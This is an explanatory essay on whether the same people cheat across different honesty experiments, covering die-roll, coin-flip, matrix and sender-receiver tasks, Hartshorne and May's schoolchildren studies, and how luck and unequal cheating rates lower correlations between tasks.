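# Do the same people cheat across different honesty experiments?

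## How experimenters tempt people to cheat

Economists and psychologists measure dishonesty by letting people earn a little money from a false report. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and types in the number, knowing that some numbers pay more than others. In another, participants mark their own puzzle sheets and collect a dollar for each puzzle they say they solved. The method is quick and cheap, and it has spread. In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) pooled 565 such experiments covering 44,050 choices.

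Most of this research compares groups, so it can show that people cheat more under one arrangement than another, but not which people cheat. It is harder to find out whether someone who lies about a die roll will also inflate a puzzle score or mislead a partner in a game. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules for gain, usually by a false report. The answer depends a lot on the tasks, which all tempt people to cheat but differ in who loses by the lie and whether the experimenter finds out who lied.

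### Die rolls

The die-roll task comes from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). The researchers ran it on students in Zurich between 2004 and 2007, adding it to the end of other people's experiments because it took less than ten minutes. Each student received a six-sided die and read on a screen that they would earn a bonus for filling in a questionnaire, and that the amount would depend on a roll. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs (a franc was then worth about 80 US cents) and a 6 paid nothing. The student rolled, remembered the number and typed it in.

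The experimenters tried to make lying feel safe by staying out of the room. They also encouraged students to roll again as often as they liked, supposedly to check that the die was fair, although every screen carried a reminder that only the first roll counted. After a few extra rolls, the die no longer showed the result of the first, and a student who wanted to lie could report a number that had actually come up on a later roll.

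If everyone is honest, each of the six payoffs should appear in about 16.7 per cent of reports. Among 389 first-time participants, 35 per cent claimed five francs, the top payoff, and 6.43 per cent reported a 6, which pays nothing. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi used these figures to estimate how many people were honest and how many would claim five francs whatever they rolled. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, so the people who reported one were presumably telling the truth. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so there should be about six times as many honest people as reported sixes, or 39 per cent of the sample. Claims of five francs exceeded chance by about 18 percentage points, but this excess leaves out people who would have lied to get five francs if they hadn't rolled a 5. Multiplying it by 6/5 to include them puts the second estimate at 22 per cent at most.

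That leaves many people in between. Four francs, the second-highest payoff, made up 27 per cent of reports, far more than the one in six expected by chance, so some students lied but claimed less than the maximum. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that they were disguising the lie, since a 4 looks less suspicious than a 5. Modesty may also explain a little of it. When 34 other students could take any sum from zero to five francs without rolling a die or breaking a rule, 29 took five francs, four took four and one took one.

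Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested whether students held back because the experimenter could see what each of them had claimed. They gave each student an envelope holding five one-franc coins. The students took out what they claimed to have won, sealed the rest in a second envelope and dropped it in a box by the door, so that nobody could connect a claim with a person. The pattern of claims barely changed.

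Many later experimenters use a simpler pay scale. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the participant rolls the die under a paper cup and earns one dollar for a 1, two for a 2, and so on up to six.

### Coin flips and mind games

A coin-flip task offers the same temptation with only two outcomes. Participants toss a coin in private and report the result, knowing that one side pays and the other pays nothing. Those who lose can't tell a modest lie, because the only false report available is the opposite of what happened. Gerlach and colleagues trace the task to an experiment with children that Bucciol and Piovesan published in 2011.

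Suppose that 100 people do this and 65 claim a win. Honest reports would give about 50 wins, so roughly 15 of the claims are false. Those 15 lies came from the 50 or so people who lost the toss, so about 30 per cent of the losers lied. The coin decides at random who loses, so about 30 per cent of the winners should also have lied if they had lost. In total, about 30 of the 100 people would lie after losing, but about half of them won and had no need to.

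If *p* is the chance of an honest win and *r* is the share of people who claim a win, the share who would lie after losing is (*r* − *p*) / (1 − *p*), provided nobody who wins reports a loss. *Utilizing Incentivized Economic Experiments to Test for Social Skills Acquisition*, a study protocol that uses similar tasks, reports that about 85 per cent of the children in Bucciol and Piovesan's experiment claimed the paying side. With *p* = 1/2, the formula implies that about 70 per cent of the children would have lied about a loss.

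The estimate describes the group and can't identify who lied. In the example of 100 people, an honest group would report 65 or more wins less than once in 500 tries, so somebody almost certainly lied. But any one of the 65 people who claimed a win is more likely to have won than to have lied, by 50 to 15. Only the 35 people who admitted losing are known to have told the truth when they could have gained by lying, and they are only about half of those who would have done so, because the others won.

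Reis, Pfister and colleagues (2023) ran a mind game online in *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*. Participants thought of a number from 1 to 8 and wrote it on paper at home. On the next screen, they saw a random number from the same range and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Reporting a match paid an extra 50 pence. Honest participants would report a match 12.5 per cent of the time. Other versions use six numbered cards in an envelope, with one chance in six of an honest match.

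Making honest wins rarer also makes a claimed win stronger evidence of cheating. If 30 of 100 people claimed a match in the eight-number game, only 12 or 13 of those claims would be true on average. Any one claimant would then be more likely than not to have lied, but the claim alone wouldn't prove it.

Experimenters can also learn about individuals by repeating the game. Mol, van der Heijden and Potters (2020), in *(Not) alone in the world*, seated 118 people in a virtual-reality pub in front of a slot machine with two windows. In each of 30 rounds, participants silently chose the left or right window, pulled the handle, saw two different numbers and then reported which window they had chosen. The numbers were 5, 10 or 15, and one round picked at random paid out in euros. An honest player would report the window with the higher number about half the time, and would have less than a 5 per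 cent chance of doing so in 20 or more rounds. Of the 118 participants, 71 did so in at least 20 rounds, compared with about six expected if everyone had been honest.

This is much stronger evidence that a person cheated than one coin flip would be, but no single round proves a lie, and a few of the 71 may have been lucky. Experimenters who collect many rounds do not always use them to judge individuals. In *Beyond attention*, a drug study, participants rolled a die 25 times in an isolated room, with an even chance of winning each time. The researchers looked for cheating by comparing each group's share of wins with 50 per cent.

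### Puzzles that participants mark themselves

Mazar, Amir and Ariely introduced the matrix task in 2008. It lets people lie about how well they performed rather than about a chance outcome. In the usual form, as Gerlach and colleagues describe it, participants get a sheet of matrices, each containing 12 three-digit numbers, and must find the two numbers in each matrix that add up to exactly 10.00 (4.56 and 5.44, for example). Time runs out before most people finish. Participants then count their own solutions and pay themselves for each one, often a dollar.

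Probability theory can't predict how many matrices an honest person will solve, so the experimenter needs a comparison. In the simpler design, one randomly chosen group marks its own sheets while the experimenter checks another group's. If the self-marking group reports more solutions on average, the difference is an estimate of cheating, again for the group as a whole rather than for any one person. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi say that in Mazar and colleagues' experiment, people who could cheat reported about 10 per cent more correct answers, and nobody claimed to have solved everything.

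The other design detects cheating by individuals. Participants copy their score onto a separate collection slip, not knowing that a code links the slip to their puzzle sheet. The experimenter later compares what each person solved with what that person claimed, and can distinguish someone who claimed one extra matrix from someone who claimed ten. But a gap between the two numbers is not always a lie because, as Gerlach and colleagues point out, people miscount or mistakenly believe they have found a pair that adds up to ten.

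The matrix task is still used, although the finding that made it famous, that moral reminders reduce cheating, failed to replicate. The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* recounts that in the original experiment, participants with a chance to cheat reported solving 1.45 fewer matrices if they had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments than if they had recalled ten books. The replication's main analysis pooled 19 studies with 4,674 people in total. Participants who got the moral reminder reported solving 0.11 *more* matrices, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. FORRT's entry on *The Dishonesty of Honest People* in an online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed. This result casts doubt on whether moral reminders curb cheating, but not on whether the matrix task can measure it.

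### Messages to another player

In the tasks described so far, the experimenter pays for a false report and no other participant loses money. *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) introduced the sender-receiver game, in which a lie can cost another participant money. There are two options, A and B, and only the sender knows what each pays. The sender picks one of two ready-made messages, either that option A will earn the receiver more or that option B will. The receiver reads the message and chooses an option, which determines what both are paid.

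Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) describe the three versions of Gneezy's sender-receiver game in *Deception: The Role of Guilt*. In each, option A was better for the receiver and option B was better for the sender, so message B, which claimed that B was better for the receiver, was a lie. About 80 per cent of receivers followed the message, and senders expected roughly that share to do so. Gneezy also ran a comparison in which the first player chose between the same payoffs without sending a message, and the choice had an 80 per cent chance of taking effect.

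| Sender's gain if B is chosen | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Players who chose B when no message was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

Gneezy concluded that people dislike lying itself, because many who would take the money openly would not lie to get it. People also care how much the lie harms the receiver. With the sender's gain fixed at $1, raising the receiver's loss from $1 to $10 halved the rate of lying.

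The experimenter knows the payoffs and sees the message, and so can tell whether each sender told the truth without adjusting for luck or using a control group. It is less clear what that choice shows about the sender's honesty. Gerlach and colleagues cite work by Sutter showing that some senders tell the truth because they expect the receiver to disbelieve it, so they count as honest even though they intend to deceive. Others may tell the truth more to protect the other player's money than to be honest, a motive that matters little when the only loser is a research budget. Lying also breaks no rule of this game, because the experimenter offers the false message as one of two options, whereas a participant who misreports a die roll has ignored an instruction.

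### Recording private outcomes in secret

In *Cheaters, Liars, or Both?*, Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues (2020) built a coin-flipping website that stored every result, so that they could learn how the coin fell while the flip still seemed private. They asked participants to flip once on their own phones, using that site or any similar one, and then report the outcome on a separate computer or form. White paid a $5 bonus, and black paid nothing beyond the $1 that everyone received. Because participants used their own devices and could choose the website, they had reason to think that nobody else could see the flip. The final sample was 93 people in a laboratory and 85 on MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs.

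In the laboratory sample, 77 per cent of participants claimed white, as did 80 per cent of the online sample, similar to the results of other coin-flip studies. The experimenters then used the stored results to sort participants by what they had actually done.

| What the participant did | Pascual-Ezama and colleagues' label | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped white and reported it | Lucky | 44% | 49% |
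| Flipped black and reported it | Honest | 22% | 19% |
| Flipped black, kept flipping until white came up, reported white | Cheater non-liar | 10% | 3.5% |
| Flipped black once and reported white | Liar | 13% | 3.5% |
| Reported white without flipping | Radical dishonest | 11% | 25% |

The labels separate lying from other rule-breaking. A person who keeps flipping until white appears has disobeyed the instruction to flip once, but did see the outcome they report. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues think this weighs less on the conscience than a false statement. They also wonder why anyone prepared to lie would flip at all, and suggest that such people may be hoping for white so that they don't have to lie.

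The records can also be used to check estimates of cheating made from group totals. For the laboratory sample, the coin-flip rule implies that about 55 per cent would claim white after losing. The records show that 59 per cent of those who did not get white on a first flip claimed it anyway. For the online sample, the estimate is 60 per cent and the recorded figure is 63 per cent. The group estimates are about right on the amount of cheating, but they do not show who cheated or how.

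Pascual-Ezama and colleagues had to infer who was "radical dishonest," since a person who never flips leaves no recorded result. They applied the label to people who reported within five seconds of receiving the instructions, too fast to have opened another website. They dropped 28 slower participants who had not used the study's site, because those people might have flipped a coin elsewhere. Nearly half of the participants flipped white, the winning color, and reported it truthfully. The records don't show what these people would have reported after flipping black, which is a more serious limit.

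A second experiment replaced the coin with a die, using Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's pay scale, and the same types appeared among 172 new participants. This time, some participants cheated but claimed less than the maximum. In the online sample, 12 per cent apparently did so without rolling the die.

Secret recording works only if participants do not suspect it. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* compared a mind game with a game in which the random draw appeared on the participant's screen, where an experimenter could have logged it. Being observable affected behaviour strongly enough to hide differences between experimental conditions, and the paper recommends mind games for online work. An experimenter who tries to identify exactly who lied therefore risks changing how many people lie.

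### From tasks to people

To find out whether the same people cheat in two tasks, a researcher gives both tasks to one group of participants, scores each person on each task and usually computes the correlation between the two sets of scores, a number between −1 and 1. The correlation is near 1 if people who score high on one task also score high on the other, near 0 if scores on one don't help predict scores on the other, and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other.

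The calculation needs a score for every individual, and the kind of score varies widely between tasks. A coded matrix sheet shows how many solutions a person invented or miscounted. A sender-receiver game shows whether a person sent a true or a false message. After a single private coin flip, the researcher knows only whether the person claimed a win, which an honest person will do half the time. That luck moves a correlation towards zero even when the same people cheat on different tasks.

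## What it means to cheat consistently

Even if an experimenter knew exactly who cheated and who was just lucky in two tasks, "the same people cheat" could mean two different things.

Relative consistency means that people who cheat more than others in one task also cheat more than others in the next. Absolute consistency means that a person behaves the same way in both tasks. Suppose Anna adds one matrix to her puzzle score and Ben adds four. When the pay per matrix doubles, Anna adds three and Ben adds eight. Neither is consistent in the absolute sense, but their relative consistency holds because Ben still cheats more than Anna. Conversely, if all players cheat by the same amount in both tasks, they are consistent in the absolute sense, but a correlation can't be calculated because nobody cheats more than anybody else.

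Everyday talk about character tends to assume absolute consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of a woman who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers. Few people would call her honest. She might still be more honest than her classmates with each audience, if they lie to their friends as well and tell their teachers bigger lies. A correlation would reflect only her standing relative to her classmates. If everyone in a study invented exactly two more solutions in the second task than in the first, the correlation would be 1.

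### Two tasks and 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people each do two tasks, A and B, and 300 cheat in each. The totals don't show how many people cheated in both, which could be anywhere from none to all 300.

When each person's score is just "cheated" or "did not cheat", statisticians call the correlation the phi coefficient. If *p* is the share of people who cheat in A, *q* the share who cheat in B and *b* the share who cheat in both, then

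φ = (*b* − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

If cheating in A is unrelated to cheating in B, the expected overlap is *pq*, which here is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 90 people. Phi measures how far the actual overlap is from 90, on a scale set by the two cheating rates.

| Cheat in both | Cheat in A only | Cheat in B only | Cheat in neither | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 1 |
| 195 | 105 | 105 | 595 | 0.5 |
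| 90 | 210 | 210 | 490 | 0 |
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 400 | −0.43 |

When the cheating rates in A and B are equal, phi is the difference between the share of A's cheaters who cheat in B and the share of A's honest participants who do. If 195 people cheat in both tasks, 65 per cent of those who cheated in A cheat again in B (195 of 300), compared with 15 per cent of those who were honest in A (105 of 700). The difference is 50 percentage points, so phi is 0.5.

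In the row with a phi of zero, 580 of the 1,000 people do the same thing in both tasks, because 90 cheat twice and 490 are honest twice. A researcher could truthfully report that most participants behaved consistently, even though knowing what people did in A would not help predict what they did in B. Honesty is common in both tasks, so many people are honest twice by chance. The share of people who repeat their behaviour therefore means little without a comparison to the share expected by chance.

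### When one task tempts more people than the other

Phi can reach 1 only if the two tasks have the same cheating rate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 300 cheat in A and 600 cheat in B, including all 300 who cheat in A. People are then as consistent as the two cheating rates allow, since no one who cheats in A is honest in B. But the other 300 people who cheat in B are honest in A, and these mismatches lower phi to (0.30 − 0.18) / √(0.21 × 0.24), or about 0.53.

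A correlation of 0.53 is the highest possible when the cheating rates are 30 and 60 per cent. For any two rates, the maximum is the square root of the ratio of the smaller odds of cheating to the larger. Here the odds are 3 to 7 and 6 to 4, which give √(0.429 / 1.5), or 0.53. A correlation of 0.5 between two such tasks therefore means that people are almost as consistent as the rates allow, though a reader might take it to mean that they are only moderately consistent.

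Real tasks can differ by far more than this. Time magazine reported a test by Mark May, a psychologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, on 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. Three per cent of the pupils cheated when teachers watched closely, and 80 per cent cheated when the teachers left the room or paid no attention. With those rates, phi cannot exceed 0.09. Three per cent of 245 is about seven children, and even if all seven also cheated when unwatched, that would be weak evidence of consistency, because seven pupils picked at random would all have cheated when unwatched about one time in five.

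### A price for everyone

A simple theory predicts this nested pattern. According to the theory, people have different thresholds for temptation, and each person cheats if a task is tempting enough to reach theirs. How tempting a task is depends on the money, the risk of discovery and the harm to others. Anyone who cheats on a less tempting task will therefore also cheat on a more tempting one.

On this threshold account, relative consistency is perfect but absolute consistency is not, because people change their behaviour from task to task while the order of their thresholds stays fixed. Phi is therefore at its ceiling. The account also predicts that nobody will cheat in the less tempting task and be honest in the more tempting one. In the example with rates of 30 and 60 per cent, that group should be empty. If behaviour in the two tasks were unrelated, it would contain 120 people, 40 per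 cent of the 300 who cheated in A. A table showing who did what in both tasks is therefore more informative than phi alone, at least where the experimenter can see who cheated. If the experimenter sees only claimed wins, honest winners will be counted among the apparent cheats, and some will appear in the group that should be empty.

Some supporting evidence comes from an experiment by Gibson, Tanner and Wagner, which *The Adaptive Liar* (Garcia-Rada, Mann and colleagues, 2018) describes. Some people started to cheat as the reward for lying rose, while others stayed honest throughout. Which group a person fell into depended on how far they treated honesty as a value not to be traded for money. The experiment varied the reward but not the kind of lie, so it bears on whether people differ in the reward they need to tell one kind of lie. It doesn't show whether someone who tells that lie for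 a small reward would also tell other kinds for a small reward.

Money may also be a poor measure of temptation. Garcia-Rada and colleagues note that experiments disagree on whether higher payoffs increase cheating, and that a meta-analysis of die-roll tasks found no such effect. If people's prices were sums of money spread evenly across the population, raising the payoff should always lead a few more people to cheat. The threshold account could still hold if people respond mostly to other things, such as the chance of getting caught or the harm to a victim. Senders in Gneezy's games, for instance, lied less when the receiver stood to lose more. But different people played each version, so no one knows whether those who lied when the receiver's loss was larger would also have lied when it was smaller.

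The account fails if people differ in which tasks they find more tempting. One person may inflate a puzzle score but refuse to mislead another player, while a second may mislead a rival but never falsify a form, so neither has a single threshold for cheating. The psychologist Walter Mischel and colleagues argued that such patterns are a stable part of personality, with a person reliably doing one thing in situation A and another in situation B. Each person would then be predictable, but the correlation between tasks across the whole group could be close to zero.

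Garcia-Rada and colleagues propose an intermediate view, that dishonesty clusters by area of life. They asked 1,079 people in five countries how likely they would be to commit various dishonest acts, 56 in all, in eight areas including work, romantic relationships, religion and dealings with government. As the researchers had predicted, a person's answers varied by area. However, these were people's forecasts of their own behaviour, and those who would lie at work may not admit it in a survey.

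### Four claims about the same people

Tasks A and B could be almost anything, and what a high correlation would show depends on what they are. People who ask whether cheating is consistent may have any of four claims in mind:

- People who lie about a die roll today will lie about another one next month. This is consistency in the same task.
- People who lie about a die roll will also falsely claim to have won a coin flip. These tasks are structurally similar: they look different but offer the same choice, a profitable false report that nobody can trace to the individual.
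- People who lie about a die roll will also mislead the other player in a sender-receiver game. This is consistency across different tasks.
- People who lie about a die roll will also dodge fares or pad their expenses. This is consistency between the laboratory and everyday life.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Someone may lie about every die roll because they know nobody can check, or because they once decided that it's acceptable to take money from a research budget. Either reason would also apply to a coin flip, but might not apply to a game in which lying harms another person. A person may even repeat a lie because telling it once made it easier to tell again. This effect, persistence, could produce a high correlation between earlier and later lying in a group of people who started out equally honest.

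Generalizing from experiments to ordinary life is even harder. In an experiment, everyone faces the same temptation. In ordinary life, people partly choose their temptations, know their victims, and may lose a job if they are caught. A person could cheat in every experiment and be honest at work, or the reverse.

People can cheat consistently in one experiment without cheating in others. For example, those who lie about die rolls may do so every time, even if they turn out not to mislead other players.

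### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

*Studies in Deceit* (1928) was the first large attempt to test such claims on the same individuals. It was written by Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, the psychologist who had tested the Manhattan pupils. According to Fairchild's (2006) thesis on the history of character education, the question mattered because American schools of the 1920s were trying to build traits such as honesty into children, assuming that a child who learned honesty in class would also be honest at home. May warned that if conduct depended on circumstances rather than traits, good habits would carry over only between situations that had something in common.

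The main studies covered 10,865 pupils, who spent an average of four hours on the tests. The pupils came from 23 groups, including wealthy private schools, city schools in immigrant districts and an orphanage. Hartshorne and May gave them 22 opportunities to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in schoolwork done at home. They also set up three opportunities to steal and asked 46 questions that a child could answer with a lie.

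Many of the tests could detect cheating by an individual child. In one, pupils took a vocabulary test and handed in their papers, which the researchers secretly copied. At a later session, the pupils got their papers back with an answer key and marked them without supervision. The researchers could then compare the papers with the copies to see which answers had been changed. The coded version of the matrix task used a similar method 80 years later. In another test, children had to solve a block puzzle with their eyes shut. Three successes in a row would happen by luck only once in 4,096 attempts, so a child who managed it had almost certainly peeked.

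To test stealing, Hartshorne and May gave each child a box of puzzles containing a dime, which seemed to belong to a puzzle that nobody had asked them to solve. The children returned the boxes to a large container at the front of the room, but the boxes were numbered to match the seating plan, so the researchers could see who had kept the coin. To test lying, they asked children whether they had cheated on the other tests, and also asked questions about good and bad behaviour that tempted children to make themselves look better. Only children who had cheated had a reason to lie about cheating, so some connection between cheating and lying was bound to appear.

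As Garcia-Rada and colleagues summarise the results, children were fairly consistent when they repeated a test in the same situation, and tests with similar motives or settings correlated more highly than dissimilar ones. Across different situations, any two measures of a child's honesty correlated at only about 0.2. In the example of 1,000 people with 300 cheats in each task, a phi of 0.2 would mean that 44 per cent of those who cheated in A also cheated in B, compared with 24 per cent of those who were honest in A. That difference is real, but it would predict any one child's behaviour poorly.

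Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait. According to what they called the doctrine of specificity, a child's conduct depends more on the circumstances than on "any mysterious entity residing within the child" (quoted in Fairchild). It depends on the situation, what the child has learned in similar situations, and how well the child understands what the behaviour implies. Hartshorne and May said that they had measured deception only in the types of situation they studied.

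The doctrine combines two claims that need different evidence. The jump from 3 to 80 per cent in May's Manhattan school shows that circumstances can decide whether most children cheat. Children are therefore not absolutely consistent, but the threshold account predicts this, so it is not evidence against a lasting difference between more and less honest children. Only the low correlations are, and they are weaker evidence than they look because unequal cheating rates and the unreliability of a single test both push correlations down. Some of Hartshorne and May's other findings also count somewhat against the idea that honesty doesn't depend on anything lasting in the child. They reported that deception runs in families about as strongly as eye colour, and that children had acquired whatever consistency they had before the fifth grade (about age ten).

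### Burton's reanalysis

Other researchers soon looked for a common factor in the same data. Maller, who had worked on the project as a graduate student, applied a check devised by the psychologist Charles Spearman. If one factor produces all the correlations among four tests, then the correlation between tests 1 and 2 multiplied by that between 3 and 4 should equal the correlation between 1 and 3 multiplied by that between 2 and 4. Even low correlations can pass this check, because it depends on their pattern, not their size. Garcia-Rada and colleagues count Maller among those who continued to argue for a common moral factor.

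Roger Burton published the best-known reanalysis in 1963. He used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between children. This combination, called the first component, accounted for more than a third of the variance, and Burton took that as support for a general tendency towards honesty or dishonesty.

"More than a third" of the variance and "a correlation of 0.2" can describe the same data, although the first sounds much stronger. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* of the variance. For six tests that all correlate at 0.2, that is exactly one third. For six unrelated tests it is one sixth, because each component accounts for an equal share. Burton's result is therefore good evidence against the extreme view that a child's behaviour in one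 test has nothing to do with behaviour in another, but the correlations are still low and more than half of the variance lies outside the shared component.

The analysis also cannot show whether the children's scores had honesty in common or something else. Hartshorne and May found that cheating varied with intelligence and with social and economic background, and a child who expects to do well on a test has less reason to cheat on it. Most of the children's opportunities to cheat were in classroom work, so a component drawn largely from such tests could reflect how children behave at school rather than how honest they are in general.

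Averages over many tests correlate more strongly than single tests do, because an average varies less from one set of occasions to another. Garcia-Rada and colleagues cite William Fleeson and his co-authors, who returned to Hartshorne and May's data in 2014 and argued that low correlations between single tests do not rule out a broad trait. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.2, children's averages over ten tests should correlate at about 0.7 with their averages over ten others. A teacher with those averages could predict with some confidence which pupils would cheat more often over a school year, but would still often be wrong about who would pocket the dime on that one test.

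## How luck hides consistent cheating

Suppose that 1,000 people each toss two coins in private and are paid for every win they claim. On both tosses, 300 of them claim a win whatever the coin shows, and the other 700 tell the truth. The cheating is perfectly consistent, so a researcher who knew who the 300 were would calculate a correlation of 1 between cheating on the first toss and cheating on the second. But the researcher sees only the claims, which correlate at about 0.23.

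| | Claim a win on toss 2 | Admit a loss on toss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a win on toss 1 | 475 | 175 |
| Admit a loss on toss 1 | 175 | 175 |

The figure is low because of the honest people. About 175 of them win both tosses and make the same claims as the 300 cheaters. Another 350 win one toss and lose the other, so they seem to have changed their behaviour when only their luck changed. Of the 650 people who claim a win on the first toss, 73 per cent claim one on the second, compared with 50 per cent of those who admit a loss. The difference is 23 percentage points, which gives a phi of 0.23.

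Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation." Its size depends on each measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. For simple cheating tasks, researchers can work out reliability from the rules of the game and the number of claimed wins.

### The reliability of one report

Let *d* be the share of people who always claim a win, and *p* the chance of really winning. Everyone else tells the truth, so the share of people who claim a win is

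*q* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*

Each person scores 1 for a claimed win and 0 for an admitted loss. The variance of these scores, a measure of their spread, is *q*(1 − *q*). Part of it comes from the difference between cheaters, who always score 1, and honest people, who score *p* on average. This part equals *d*(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)², and the rest comes from luck.

Reliability is the first quantity divided by the second. The only people who admit a loss are honest people who lost, so 1 − *q* equals (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*), and most of the terms cancel:

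reliability = *d*(1 − *p*) / *q*

The top of this fraction is the share of people who lost and lied, and the bottom is the share who claimed a win. The reliability of a single report is therefore the share of claimed wins that are false. In the example, 150 of the 650 claimed wins on each toss are false, so the reliability is 0.23.

If the same people cheat in two such tasks, the correlation between their claims equals this reliability. Luck in one task is independent of luck in the other, so the claims correlate only because cheaters differ from honest people. If the tasks have different chances of winning, the correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

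In a coin-toss experiment reported in *General Belief in a Just World Is Positively Associated with Dishonest Behavior*, 63.3 per cent of about 500 participants claimed to have tossed the winning side. The paper estimates that 26.6 per cent were prepared to cheat and that about 21 per cent of the claimed wins were false. If the same people had tossed a second coin and cheated with perfect consistency, their two claims would have correlated at only about 0.21.

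Reliability is higher when honest wins are rare or when more people cheat:

| Share who always claim a win | Coin flip (*p* = 1/2) | Guessing a die roll (*p* = 1/6) | Mind game with eight numbers (*p* = 1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Two research teams could therefore study equally consistent people and report correlations of 0.23 and 0.68 just because one used coins and the other used a mind game with eight numbers.

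Suppose a die-roll task pays a different amount for each number, with a 6 paying most, and 30 per cent of people always report a 6 while the rest report what they rolled. Honest rolls average 3.5, so cheaters score 2.5 points higher on average, which contributes 0.3 × 0.7 × 2.5², or 1.31, to the variance. Honest people's luck contributes 0.7 × 2.92, or 2.04. The reliability is therefore 1.31 / 3.35, or 0.39.

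The researcher could measure cheating more reliably by counting each report only as "six" or "not six". The task then becomes a game with a one-in-six chance of winning, and its reliability rises to 0.60. The difference between an honest 1 and an honest 5 is pure luck, so ignoring it removes noise. But this works only if cheaters report sixes, and many of Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's participants seem to have lied without claiming the top payoff.

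### Rarer wins and more rounds

An easy remedy, judging from the table, is to use a game that people seldom win honestly. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, by Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues, recommends this to corruption researchers but warns that the chance of winning may change how much people lie. It cites a large meta-analysis by Abeler and colleagues that found more dishonesty in games that were easier to win. People may feel more conspicuous claiming a one-in-eight win than claiming to have won a coin toss. If so, a harder game would measure cheating more precisely but also reduce it.

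Researchers can also repeat the task. If one round has reliability *R*, the average of *k* rounds has reliability

*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

The Spearman–Brown formula calculates how reliability rises with the number of rounds, assuming that people keep the same tendency to cheat and that each round's luck is independent. If 30 per cent of people always claim a win and the rest report honestly, one coin flip has a reliability of 0.23, five have 0.60, ten have 0.75 and thirty have 0.90. Ten flips are more reliable than one because a cheater claims ten wins, while an honest person wins about five and has less than one chance in 1,000 of winning all ten.

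*The Effect of Observing Multiple Private Information Outcomes* (2020) describes an experiment that compared reports of several private outcomes with reports of one. People who reported several outcomes told far fewer big lies, apparently because they realized an extreme result would expose them, but small exaggerations became widespread.

Cheaters who limit their claims could undo much of the benefit of repetition. If the 30 per cent who cheat claim exactly seven wins out of ten instead of all ten, the reliability of the total falls from 0.75 to 0.32, because many honest people win seven tosses or more. Asking for each result separately, and paying for one round picked at random, might make people think less about their total, but a careful cheater will still notice a long winning streak.

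Secretly recording the true outcomes removes luck more directly, because the researcher can look only at what the losers reported. This discards about half the sample in a coin-flip task and about three quarters in a comparison of two such tasks, since only a quarter of people will lose both tosses. Recording the outcomes also brings back the risk that participants suspect someone is watching.

### Correcting the correlation

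Instead of changing the experiment, a researcher can correct the result. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

For two coin flips with a reliability of 0.23 each, this means dividing the observed correlation by 0.23. A correlation of 0.23 becomes 1, and one of 0.12 becomes about 0.5.

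The correction is right on average but magnifies chance error in the sample. With 200 people, an observed correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, so it is typically off by about that much. Dividing by 0.23 raises the standard error to about 0.3, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends roughly 0.6 in each direction. The corrected estimate can easily exceed 1, the highest value a true correlation can take.

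In this example, having 200 people flip ten times per task lowers the standard error to about 0.09. A researcher using single flips would need about 2,000 people to get the same precision, assuming that the repetition doesn't change how people behave.

These figures treat the reliability as known, but researchers have to estimate it from the share of people who claimed a win. That adds uncertainty, and the correction becomes useless when hardly anyone cheats. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) includes a study of 650 people in which 26.3 per cent claimed a win, where honest reporting would have given 25 per cent. The implied reliability is 0.05, and dividing by a number that small turns a small sampling error into a very large correlation.

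Even after a perfect correction for luck, the phi coefficient between cheating in one task and cheating in the other cannot reach 1 if the two tasks have different cheating rates.

### People who lie sometimes, or only a little

The calculations so far divide people into those who always cheat and those who never do. Many people are in between. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) had Danish university students guess a series of die rolls and report each guess after seeing the result. They estimated that 14 to 17 per cent of the students barely cheated and 17 to 23 per cent cheated practically all the time. The rest, a clear majority, cheated on some rolls but not others.

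Occasional lying makes a single report less reliable. Suppose that 60 per cent of people lie about half of their losses and the others never lie. As before, 65 per cent of people will claim to have won a coin toss, and 23 per cent of those claims will be false. But the reliability of one report drops from 0.23 to 0.07, and that of ten reports from 0.75 to 0.41. This is because occasional liars differ less from honest people than constant liars do, and whether they lie on a particular toss partly depends on chance.

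In the extreme case, everyone reports 30 per cent of their losses as wins. The share of claimed wins is still 65 per cent, but the reliability is zero because everyone is equally dishonest. The reliability of a single report can be no higher than the share of claimed wins that are false, and it reaches that limit only if each person either always cheats after a loss or never does.

A researcher who assumes constant cheats will overestimate the reliability and correct the correlation too little. In the example of people who lie about half their losses, the researcher would divide by 0.23 instead of 0.07, and so would estimate a perfect correlation to be about 0.29.

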